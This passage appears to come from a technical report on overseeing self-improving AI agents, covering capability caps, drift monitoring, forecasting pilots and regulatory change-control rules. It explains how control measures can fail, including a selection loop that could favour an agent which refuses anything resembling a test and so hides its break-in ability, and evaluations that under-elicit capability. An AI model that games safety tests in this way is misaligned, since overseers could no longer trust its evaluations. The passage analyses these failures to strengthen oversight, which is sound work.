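Suppose *L*, *G* and β are all 1, and the loop trains on the same 10,000 examples every night with a step-mass of 0.05. After 20 nights the step-mass is 1 and the bound is 0.0005. After 100 nights it is 5 and the bound is 0.15. After 140 nights the bound exceeds 1, which is useless because the error can't be larger than 1. A limit on each night's training would not have prevented this, so the cap has to apply to the whole run. (The paper's first version omitted the exponential factor and would have given 0.001 after 100 nights.)

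The theorem assumes that replacing one training example doesn't change the schedule of steps. A self-improving agent that looks at its training results and then chooses a larger step breaks this assumption. Stopping at a fixed step-mass would still limit the amount of training, but we could no longer tell from this theorem how well the result generalises. The cap also doesn't apply to skill files, because their edits have no step size.

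### Whether the premises hold for a language-model agent

The first premise is that the data come from a fixed source. The support agent's replies affect which customers write in next, so its deployment data don't meet this condition. The revised paper treats the theorems as a baseline and says that changing or interactive data would need other statistical tools. A fixed collection of old tickets comes closer to meeting it, but a guarantee based on that collection applies only to customers like the ones who wrote those tickets.

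The capacity gate also needs a number that provably limits the whole envelope. The paper's first version suggested practical substitutes, such as the number of parameters in a neural network, the size of the collection that a retrieval system searches, or the number of functions in an agent's tool library. Nobody has shown that any of these limits the envelope of a language-model agent. The number of tools doesn't, because one tool can contain a table with an answer for every known ticket. Limiting the envelope is harder when a loop changes several parts at once, since a cap on each part may not cap the combinations. Wang and colleagues call this an open problem.

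A store of *b* bits can hold at most $2^b$ different versions of an agent, and the VC dimension of those versions can't exceed *b*. Every loop with limited storage and no changing outside sources therefore meets the theorem's requirement of finite capacity, but that capacity can still be too large in practice. A loop that may rewrite one gigabyte has a capacity of up to 8 billion, which is far too much for any validation set the company could collect.

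We can make this concrete for skill files by counting texts. If the loop may write any text of up to 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are about $10^{5000}$ possible texts. For a finite number of versions, *N*, a standard bound with no unknown constant is

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln N + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 10,000 tickets, ε is 0.76, so the gate would require an improvement of more than 100 percentage points and could never accept anything. To reduce ε to 0.05, the company would need about 2.3 million tickets, which would take 21 years to collect at 300 a day.

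This calculation is extremely pessimistic because nearly all of those texts are gibberish that no language model would propose. The set of texts a model might plausibly write is much smaller, but the theorem requires the set to be fixed before the run, and nobody knows how to describe it that early.

The theory is more useful if the company limits the loop to options that people have already approved. Suppose people approve two versions of each of the 12 skill files and the loop may only choose between them, which gives 4,096 possible agents. With 10,000 tickets, ε is about 0.024 and the required gain is 7 points. With the company's actual 200 tickets, the required gain is 37 points, so even this small set of options needs a much larger test set. The limit also prevents the loop from writing the kind of new instruction that makes language models useful in such loops.

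### Setting and measuring a capability cap

A capability cap limits what the agent can do, regardless of how many versions the loop could have chosen. Suppose the nightly rewrite may also write scripts, and the company wants to be sure the agent never becomes good at breaking into its customer database. The company builds 200 break-in exercises on a copy of the system and caps the agent's success rate at 10 percent. It has to choose that figure by judging how much risk it will accept, because no theorem can supply it.

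The company then has to allow for sampling error in the cautious direction. For a cap, this means using an upper bound on the success rate, because ability might already be too high, whereas an acceptance gate uses a lower bound to check that the candidate is better by at least a certain amount. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 10 percent, the company can accept at most 12 successes in 200 exercises, or 6 percent.

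If the company doesn't test every version, it also needs a buffer for gains in ability between tests. With an internal limit of 6 percent and a test every Sunday, an edit on Monday could take the agent past 10 percent, and the agent could stay in use for six days before the next test. To size the buffer, the company would have to predict how fast ability can rise, which AI developers have found difficult. Anthropic (2026) notes on its Responsible Scaling Policy page that the policy's first version mentioned a buffer for sixfold scaling. In one area, Anthropic's tests were not designed to establish that buffer, and it relied on observation and rough predictions because its methods couldn't give confident ones.

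According to the same page, Anthropic extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed testing. The longer interval may be worth accepting for better tests if a model changes only when people retrain it, but a loop that rewrites itself every night would go through about 180 rounds between evaluations.

The protected layer, which contains the gate, should also enforce the caps. The loop should test each candidate in isolation before the candidate handles real work, and a result above the limit should stop the loop until people have reviewed that result. Rejecting the candidate and continuing is riskier. If the loop proposes hundreds of candidates and discards those that do well on the break-in exercises, it favours candidates that fail the exercises for any reason, including an instruction to refuse anything that looks like an exercise. After enough rounds,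 the agent could look safe on the test and still be able to break in elsewhere.

### Abilities that an evaluation misses

A cap on measured capability works only if the test brings out the agent's full ability. Evaluators call this elicitation, and an under-elicited evaluation underestimates the agent's ability. A larger test measures the elicited ability more precisely but doesn't correct the underestimate.

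Suppose the support agent has a 5 percent chance of success on each attempt at any exercise. An evaluation with one attempt per exercise will give a result of about 5 percent, which is within the limit. An agent that can try each exercise 20 times will succeed on about 64 percent of the exercises, and it can detect each success because it gains access to the database.

In its 2024 review of the policy's first year, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had not used basic techniques such as picking the best of several attempts or letting the model write out its reasoning. It considered the risk of a substantial underestimate low and began tracking such gaps systematically.

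Self-improving agents add another source of error, because the loop itself elicits ability. On BrowseComp-Plus, Xu's original scaffold would have stayed well below a cap of 50 percent, but the evolved one scored 90 percent with the same weights. Evaluators could reduce this error by letting a team of engineers, or a copy of the loop in a sandbox, improve the scaffold before measuring capability, though they would still find only the improvements that came up in the time available. Frozen weights may impose a ceiling, but it doesn't help here because nobody can calculate it.

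### Resource and permission caps

Resources are much easier to measure than capability. The company can count test runs, tokens, money and rounds exactly, and an outside program can end the loop when the budget runs out. A limit of 90 rounds guarantees that the loop stops after at most 90 rounds, with no assumptions about the agent.

But a resource cap is a weak limit on ability, because a better agent does more with the same budget. With the spreadsheet tools Codex wrote for itself, the same number of tool calls would have covered about four times as many tasks like the first one. A cap can also be too tight. Wang and colleagues show that a learner moved to a machine with a fixed, finite memory may become unable to learn even a single threshold, because it can't store every value the threshold might take.

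Permission caps, such as the refund limit, don't require measuring the agent's ability. But an agent that can break into the company's systems may be able to get around them, which is one reason to have the break-in exercises as well.

The loops with the widest permissions are probably inside AI laboratories. In a paper from the research organisation RAND, *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) warn that AI systems doing research have insider-level access to a laboratory's most sensitive code, data and models. Someone who compromised such a system could subtly influence later AI systems.

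### Self-improvement thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

The closest thing to a capability cap in current practice is a threshold for AI research ability in a developer's safety framework. In these frameworks, companies state which abilities they think would be dangerous and what they will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic (2026) describes its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as voluntary in the announcement of the policy's third version.

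In March 2025, Anthropic split the AI research threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy into two. A model reaches the lower one if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the higher one if it can dramatically accelerate AI progress. The third version of the policy, from February 2026, defines such an acceleration as compressing two years of progress at the average 2018 to 2024 pace into one year. An update in April clarified that this means doubling the overall rate at which AI capabilities improve, not just the productivity of researchers.

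Suppose the pace of progress grows with the square root of research input, because experiments and computing power stay limited. Doubling researchers' productivity would then raise the pace by only 41 percent, and doubling the pace would require four times the productivity. A high share of AI-written code doesn't necessarily imply a large speedup either. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* cites Anthropic's figure that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's production codebase as of May 2026. But if a research project spends half of its time on coding and half on waiting for experiments, writing all the code instantly would only halve the project's length.

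Anthropic has so far reported models below these thresholds, with decreasing confidence. In February 2026, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and involved more subjective judgement than it would like. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic found that the model was not close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers and did not meet the test for dramatic acceleration. The July finding doesn't cover Claude Fable 5.1 or Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) from September 1 presents as two forms of its most capable model yet.

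Crossing one of these thresholds doesn't automatically stop anything. Under the policy in force until February 2026, if a model had crossed the lower threshold, Anthropic would have had to identify the main risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that the policy's first version had something closer to a cap, a commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Since April 2026 the policy has stated that Anthropic remains free to pause even when the policy doesn't require it. The company's leaders would have to decide to make such a pause, whereas a capability cap, as defined here, would stop the loop as soon as the test result came in.

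### Whether a new scaffold triggers a new evaluation

A threshold on ability can also miss a self-improving agent because of when developers test. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* criticizes the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI because new assessments mostly follow training events, such as the end of a training run or a large increase in computing power. If an agent rewrites its own scaffold between two such events, its abilities can grow without prompting a new assessment. The paper doesn't fault how the three developers elicit ability, since they already test their models with strong scaffolds. The frameworks treat gains from scaffolds as an unsolved problem.

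The paper recommends monitoring whether a scaffold is adding to its own tools or changing how it breaks down tasks, as well as whether the weights have changed. This would produce false alarms, since a loop can write new tools all year and still level off. Running a full evaluation after every edit would also be expensive. The support company could run the 200 break-in exercises after every accepted edit and save a longer test, with many attempts and expert help, for edits that add a script or a connection to another system. This cheaper plan could miss some gains in ability, because changes to existing files can also produce them, as when Xu's agents shortened the output of a search tool.

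People outside the laboratories can't yet check how close the largest loops are to any cap. Sarma and colleagues find no systematic reporting by leading developers on how much of their research AI has automated, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much of the improvement in models comes from AI-generated ideas. According to their October 2026 paper, no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

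## Forecasting a loop before deployment and fixing the permitted changes in advance

A company that has chosen a gate, limits and caps still doesn't know how its loop will behave under them. It can partly predict this by running the loop briefly under close supervision and extrapolating from the results. The forecast applies only to the loop it piloted, so the company also has to write down which changes it will permit and which events would call for a new forecast.

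### What to record in a pilot

Suppose the support company runs its loop for ten nights, with staff checking every reply before it goes out. The company records four quantities each night.

| Quantity | How the company measures it | What it helps to forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | Test tickets newly solved, minus those newly failed | How long the agent will keep improving |
| Drift | Test tickets that the version decides differently from the founder | How far behaviour will move |
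| Safety failures | Failures on a separate set of safety tickets | Whether a later version will be unsafe |
| Rejections | Candidates that the gate turned down, and why | How much the gate is holding the loop back |

Rejected candidates are easy to overlook because they never answer customers. But if the gate rejects nine out of ten candidates, it may be the reason drift is low, and the forecast would fail if the company later relaxed the gate.

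The company also has to allow for the model's randomness. If two runs of the founder differ on six tickets, a later version that differs from the founder on six tickets may not have drifted at all. Running each ticket five times and keeping the most frequent decision reduces the effect of this randomness.

The company can learn little about rare safety failures from a short pilot. If all ten versions pass, it can be 95 percent confident only that a new version has less than a 26 percent chance of being unsafe. To forecast at most a 5 percent chance of any unsafe version in the next 90 nights, it would need about 5,300 safe versions in a row, or 14 years of nightly rewrites. Both figures assume that the risk stays constant, but it changed in Shao and colleagues' customer-service simulation. The company therefore has to test every version for safety, even after a successful pilot.

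### How SAHOO monitors a loop

*SAHOO*, from March 2026, combines a drift index, checks on stated constraints and an estimate of the risk of losing earlier gains. Its experiments used Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. In each cycle, the model answers a task, a program scores the answer, and the scores go into a prompt for the next attempt at the same task. This is closer to repeatedly revising one answer than to making edits that carry over to later tasks, so the results are only indirect evidence about self-improving agents.

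The Goal Drift Index adds up four differences between the current answers and the original ones:

$$\text{GDI} = 0.38\,d_{\text{meaning}} + 0.29\,d_{\text{distribution}} + 0.21\,d_{\text{structure}} + 0.12\,d_{\text{words}}$$

The drift index combines four weighted measures. The first is the distance between vectors that represent the meaning of the two texts being compared. The second compares recent answers as a group with the original group. The third covers length, number of lines and formatting, and the fourth compares word frequencies. The weights are those that best matched human judgements of whether an answer had drifted. The loop stops if the index exceeds 0.44.

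An index of this kind can fail to measure what matters to the support company. Suppose a new version gives the same advice as a bulleted list, and differs by 0.05 in meaning, 0.1 in distribution, 0.8 in structure and 0.2 in words. The index is then 0.24. A version that changes "we can't refund this" to "we can refund this" could score close to zero, although it reverses the decision. If the company counted changed decisions, it would count only the refund change.

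The constraint check calculates the share of a task's constraints that an answer meets, such as using valid code or not inventing facts. Any violations go into the next prompt for the model to fix. The loop stops only when an answer meets none of its constraints, so breaking one rule out of five doesn't stop it. For a rule such as checking identity before a refund, the company would need to stop the loop at the first violation.

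The third safeguard estimates the probability that the next score will fall more than δ below the best score so far:

$$R = \Phi\left(\frac{Q_{\max} - \delta - \hat Q}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $Q_{\max}$ is the best score, $\hat Q$ is the next score predicted by a straight line fitted to the past scores, σ is the standard deviation of the past scores, and Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. If the best score is 0.80, δ is 0.05, the prediction is 0.78 and σ is 0.03, the risk is 16 percent.

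This formula overstates the risk for a loop that improves steadily, because σ includes the improvement itself. Scores of 0.60, 0.65, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80 lie exactly on a line that predicts 0.85 next. The formula gives a 10 percent risk that the next score will be below 0.75, even though every score so far has been higher than the last. Measuring σ as the deviation from the line would avoid this.

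The researchers ran the system for up to 20 cycles on 63 tasks in each of three areas.

| Tasks | Quality before | Quality after | Average drift | Constraints met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code (HumanEval) | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 100% |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 100% |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 98.7% |

Truthfulness improved least and drifted most. It also accounted for all 170 constraint violations, of which 91 were fabrications. *SAHOO* suggests that more fluent answers may contain more invented facts.

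We can't tell from these results whether the safeguards helped. The paper says that a loop without them would probably drift more, but the researchers didn't run one.

The exact rates are also unreliable because several of the figures contradict each other. The paper describes 173 of 189 tasks as both 27.5 and 91.5 percent, and only the second is correct. It reports 3,780 cycles, which is 20 for every task, although its own rules should have stopped most tasks after about eight. It gives 170 as the number of constraint violations, the number of drops in quality and the number of tasks with no drop.

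### Where drift settles, and how much depends on one number

*SAHOO* also has a formula for the long-run level of drift. Let $D_c$ be the average drift after *c* cycles, *m* the mean gain in quality per cycle and *L* the contraction factor. The formula assumes that

$$D_{c+1} = L\,D_c + L\,m$$

If drift settles at a level $D^*$, another cycle leaves it unchanged, so

$$D^* = L D^* + L m, \quad \text{which gives} \quad D^* = \frac{L\,m}{1-L}$$

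This requires *L* to be below one. If *L* is one or more and the agent keeps gaining, drift grows without limit.

With a mean gain of 0.02, the limit is 0.02 at *L* = 0.5, 0.18 at *L* = 0.9 and 0.98 at *L* = 0.98. When *L* is close to one, a small error in estimating it greatly changes the predicted limit. An increase from 0.50 to 0.51 raises the limit by less than 0.001, while an increase from 0.97 to 0.98 raises it by 0.33. Under the paper's threshold of 0.44, a loop with an *L* of 0.95 would settle at 0.38 and could continue, but one with an *L* of 0.96 would approach 0.48 and have to stop.

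The linear form is an assumption. The paper defines *L* as a limit on how much drift can change when quality changes by a given amount. A loop can stay within that limit without ever moving back toward the founder, so the definition doesn't imply that each cycle multiplies the existing drift by *L*.

The researchers never fitted the formula to their data, and a rough check suggests it fits badly. Code quality rose by 0.123 in about seven cycles, or 0.017 per cycle. For drift to settle near 0.35, as it did on the code tasks, *L* would have to be about 0.95. Drift would then take about 48 cycles to get 90 percent of the way to its final level, but the measured drift levelled off after three to five.

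The paper also claims that if quality doesn't rise on average, drift grows at most with the square root of the number of cycles. Its own bound doesn't support this claim either, because the bound adds up the size of every change in quality, whether up or down. If quality alternately rises and falls by 0.02, that sum grows in direct proportion to the number of cycles.

### A forecast for the support agent

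The support company first declares what its loop may change. Each night, the loop may rewrite one of the 12 skill files, up to a length of 1,000 words. It may not write scripts or edit the test tickets, the gate, the rewriting program, the refund limit or the rule about identity checks. The model stays the same.

The company would like to claim that, with at least 95 percent probability, no version in the next 90 nights will differ from the founder on more than 20 of the 200 test tickets. In the ten-night pilot, the number of differing tickets starts at 0 and then goes

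3, 5, 8, 8, 11, 10, 12, 13, 12, 14.

The gate rejected one candidate, on the fourth night, and no version failed a safety ticket. The last version solves 150 test tickets, compared with 140 for the founder. It solves 12 that the founder failed and fails 2 that the founder solved. A useless set of changes would do this well only 0.6 percent of the time, but the gate chose the changes using these same tickets, so the company needs new tickets to measure the gain.

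To forecast drift, the company fits a straight line that predicts each night's number from the previous one:

$$D_{k+1} = a + c\,D_k$$

Here *c* is the contraction factor, and *a* is the number of new differences that a night adds when there are none yet. This is the same kind of formula as before, except that the company estimates *a* directly instead of assuming that it equals *Lm*. With *x* for a night's number and *y* for the next night's, the usual least-squares estimate is

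$$c = \frac{\sum (x-\bar x)(y-\bar y)}{\sum (x-\bar x)^2} = \frac{129.8}{167.6} \approx 0.77$$

and *a* is about 3.2. The forecast is that drift will settle at *a*/(1 − *c*), or about 14 tickets.

That is well below 20, but it depends on the estimate of *c*, which has a standard error of 0.10 and a 95 percent interval from 0.54 to 1.01. The table shows the forecast for several values of *c* in that range. Each row uses the line through the middle of the pilot data with that value of *c* as its slope.

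| Contraction factor | New differences per night (*a*) | Differing tickets after 90 more nights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.54 | 5.2 | 11 |
| 0.77 | 3.2 | 14 |
| 0.90 | 2.2 | 22 |
| 1.00 | 1.4 | 140 |

Drift settles below 20 only if *c* is below 0.88, which is about one standard error above the estimate. Ten nights of data therefore can't support the company's claim. The true value of *c* is also more likely to be above the estimate than below it, because short series and noisy counts both tend to make the estimate too low.

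The company needs more data to narrow this range. It could replay the loop from the founder on different ten-day stretches of old tickets. If four such pilots looked like the first, it could be 95 percent confident that *c* is below about 0.86. One pilot of 40 nights would give a bound of about 0.87 if the later nights followed the same line, but four separate pilots would also show whether *c* varies from one set of tickets to another. Replays leave out customers' reactions to the agent, so at least one pilot has to involve real customers.

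Even if *c* were exactly 0.77, drift would fluctuate around 14 tickets with a standard deviation of about two. The chance of exceeding 20 would be roughly 0.2 percent on any one night and up to 15 percent over 90 nights, which is still too high to support the claim. The company can add the limit to the gate, so that no candidate goes live if it differs from the founder on more than 20 tickets. The design then ensures that the claim holds for those tickets. The forecast is still useful for predicting how often the gate will enforce the limit, which is about 0.15 times in 90 nights.

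### When to stop and when to forecast again

The company can now set its stopping rules before the long run begins:

- If a candidate fails any safety ticket, the company rejects it and pauses the loop until people have found the cause.
- If the gate rejects a second candidate for excessive drift, the loop pauses, because the forecast made even one such rejection unlikely.
- After 90 nights, the loop stops until the company has made a new forecast.

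Some events void the forecast even if the agent still looks stable, just as new conditions can void old tests.

| Event | Why the pilot no longer applies |
|---|---|
| The provider updates the language model | The new model may propose different edits and follow the files differently |
| The company changes its prices or refund policy | Customers ask about different things, and some of the founder's decisions become wrong |
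| The agent gains a tool or a permission | The loop can reach versions that it couldn't reach in the pilot |
| The company changes the gate, the tests or the rewriting program | The pilot measured a different update procedure |

The company can also test its forecasting method by using the first five rounds of each replay to forecast the tenth, with a range that should contain the result 90 percent of the time. If the ranges contain far fewer than nine results in ten, they are too narrow. *SAHOO* has no such test, because it tracked drift as it happened and didn't compare it with an earlier prediction. It matters to compare forecasts with a real run because a forecast from theory alone can be far off, as it was for how quickly Gao and colleagues' router settled.

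A company that expects conditions to change could choose a rule that adapts to them. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) presents one for medical software. The rule uses recent results to adjust how readily it approves updates, and it can abstain from a prediction for a fixed penalty. The expected average loss is then at most that penalty plus a small chosen margin. If the support company sets the penalty at 1 point for a wrong answer and 0.20 for handing a ticket to staff, with a margin of 0.02, the expected average loss is at most 0.22 points per ticket.

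This guarantee holds even if updates and customers respond to the agent's earlier decisions. It assumes a known limit on how much any version's error rate can change from one period to the next, and a sudden new refund policy could push the change past that limit. The company would also need the correct answers for a random sample of tickets in every period. Customer ratings wouldn't meet this requirement.

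### Change plans for medical software in the United States

Manufacturers of medical software have a similar problem when they want to update a program without a new review each time. Feng explains that US policy in 2020 required them to lock their algorithms after approval, although a locked algorithm can get worse as patients and clinical practice change. In 2019, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices, proposed that manufacturers describe future changes in advance. RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reports in *FDA issues much anticipated PCCP draft guidance* that in 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to allow such plans.

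FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends a plan with three parts that closely match what the support company has written down.

| Part of the plan | Contents | Equivalent for the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes that the manufacturer plans | Rewrites of the 12 skill files, one per night |
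| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce each change | The rewriting program, the test tickets and the gate |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how to reduce the risks | The pilot results, the forecast and the stopping rules |

In the FDA's 2024 edition, the protocol covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If it authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without another submission. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) notes that a plan can include automatic updates and updates for a single hospital or patient. Because of bio-creep, the manufacturer must assess the changes cumulatively as well as individually. It must also make them exactly as the plan prescribes, and any other change still requires a new submission.

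Retraining a fixed model on new scans fits this scheme well, because the manufacturer can state what will change and how it will check the result. A loop that generates its own edits fits less well, because a description such as "the agent will rewrite its skill files" identifies where the changes will happen but not what they will be. The manufacturer could be more specific by limiting the loop to a fixed menu of approved edits, but this would remove most of the loop's freedom.

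The guidance is not legally binding, and manufacturers may use another approach that satisfies the law. It also applies only to medical devices, so the support company would have no reason to submit a plan.

### Changes fixed at the first assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has a related rule for high-risk systems, such as software that filters job applications or a safety component in certain regulated products. The provider of such a system must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements. *Article 43* requires a new assessment after any substantial modification. For a system that continues to learn in use, changes to the system and its performance don't count as a substantial modification if the provider had already determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

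This exception is demanding because it includes performance. A provider has to fix in advance both which parts may change and how the changes will affect performance. For a self-improving agent, that amounts to a forecast. A provider that can't tell from its pilot whether the drift will be 11 tickets or 140 would find it hard to argue that it had determined the agent's performance in advance.

It's also unclear which kinds of self-modification count as learning. *Recital 128*, an explanatory passage in the Act, describes learning as automatically adapting how the system carries out its functions. That description seems broad enough to include rewritten skill files as well as new weights. But the recital also lists a change of software architecture as an example of what may require a new assessment, and a loop that rewrites its own control code could make such a change overnight. Hogan Lovells'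 *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* finds the scope of the requirements unclear even for learning medical devices, a more established case.

Under Article 15 of the Act, developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must take suitable measures against any such feedback loops. This would apply to a hiring agent that learned from the careers of people it had helped select. The rule doesn't directly address an agent whose edits are unsafe for reasons other than biased feedback.

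None of these requirements applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It left the exception for learning systems and the rule on feedback loops unchanged. A system already on the market by the relevant date will generally have to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If a loop makes a small edit every night, someone will have to decide when the edits add up to a significant change.

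For most of the uses in Annex III, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so an outside body wouldn't necessarily check its forecast. The support agent probably wouldn't need an assessment, since answering questions about broadband isn't a listed use. AI research isn't listed either, so the rules on predetermined changes wouldn't cover a laboratory's loop merely because it improves the laboratory's own research agents.
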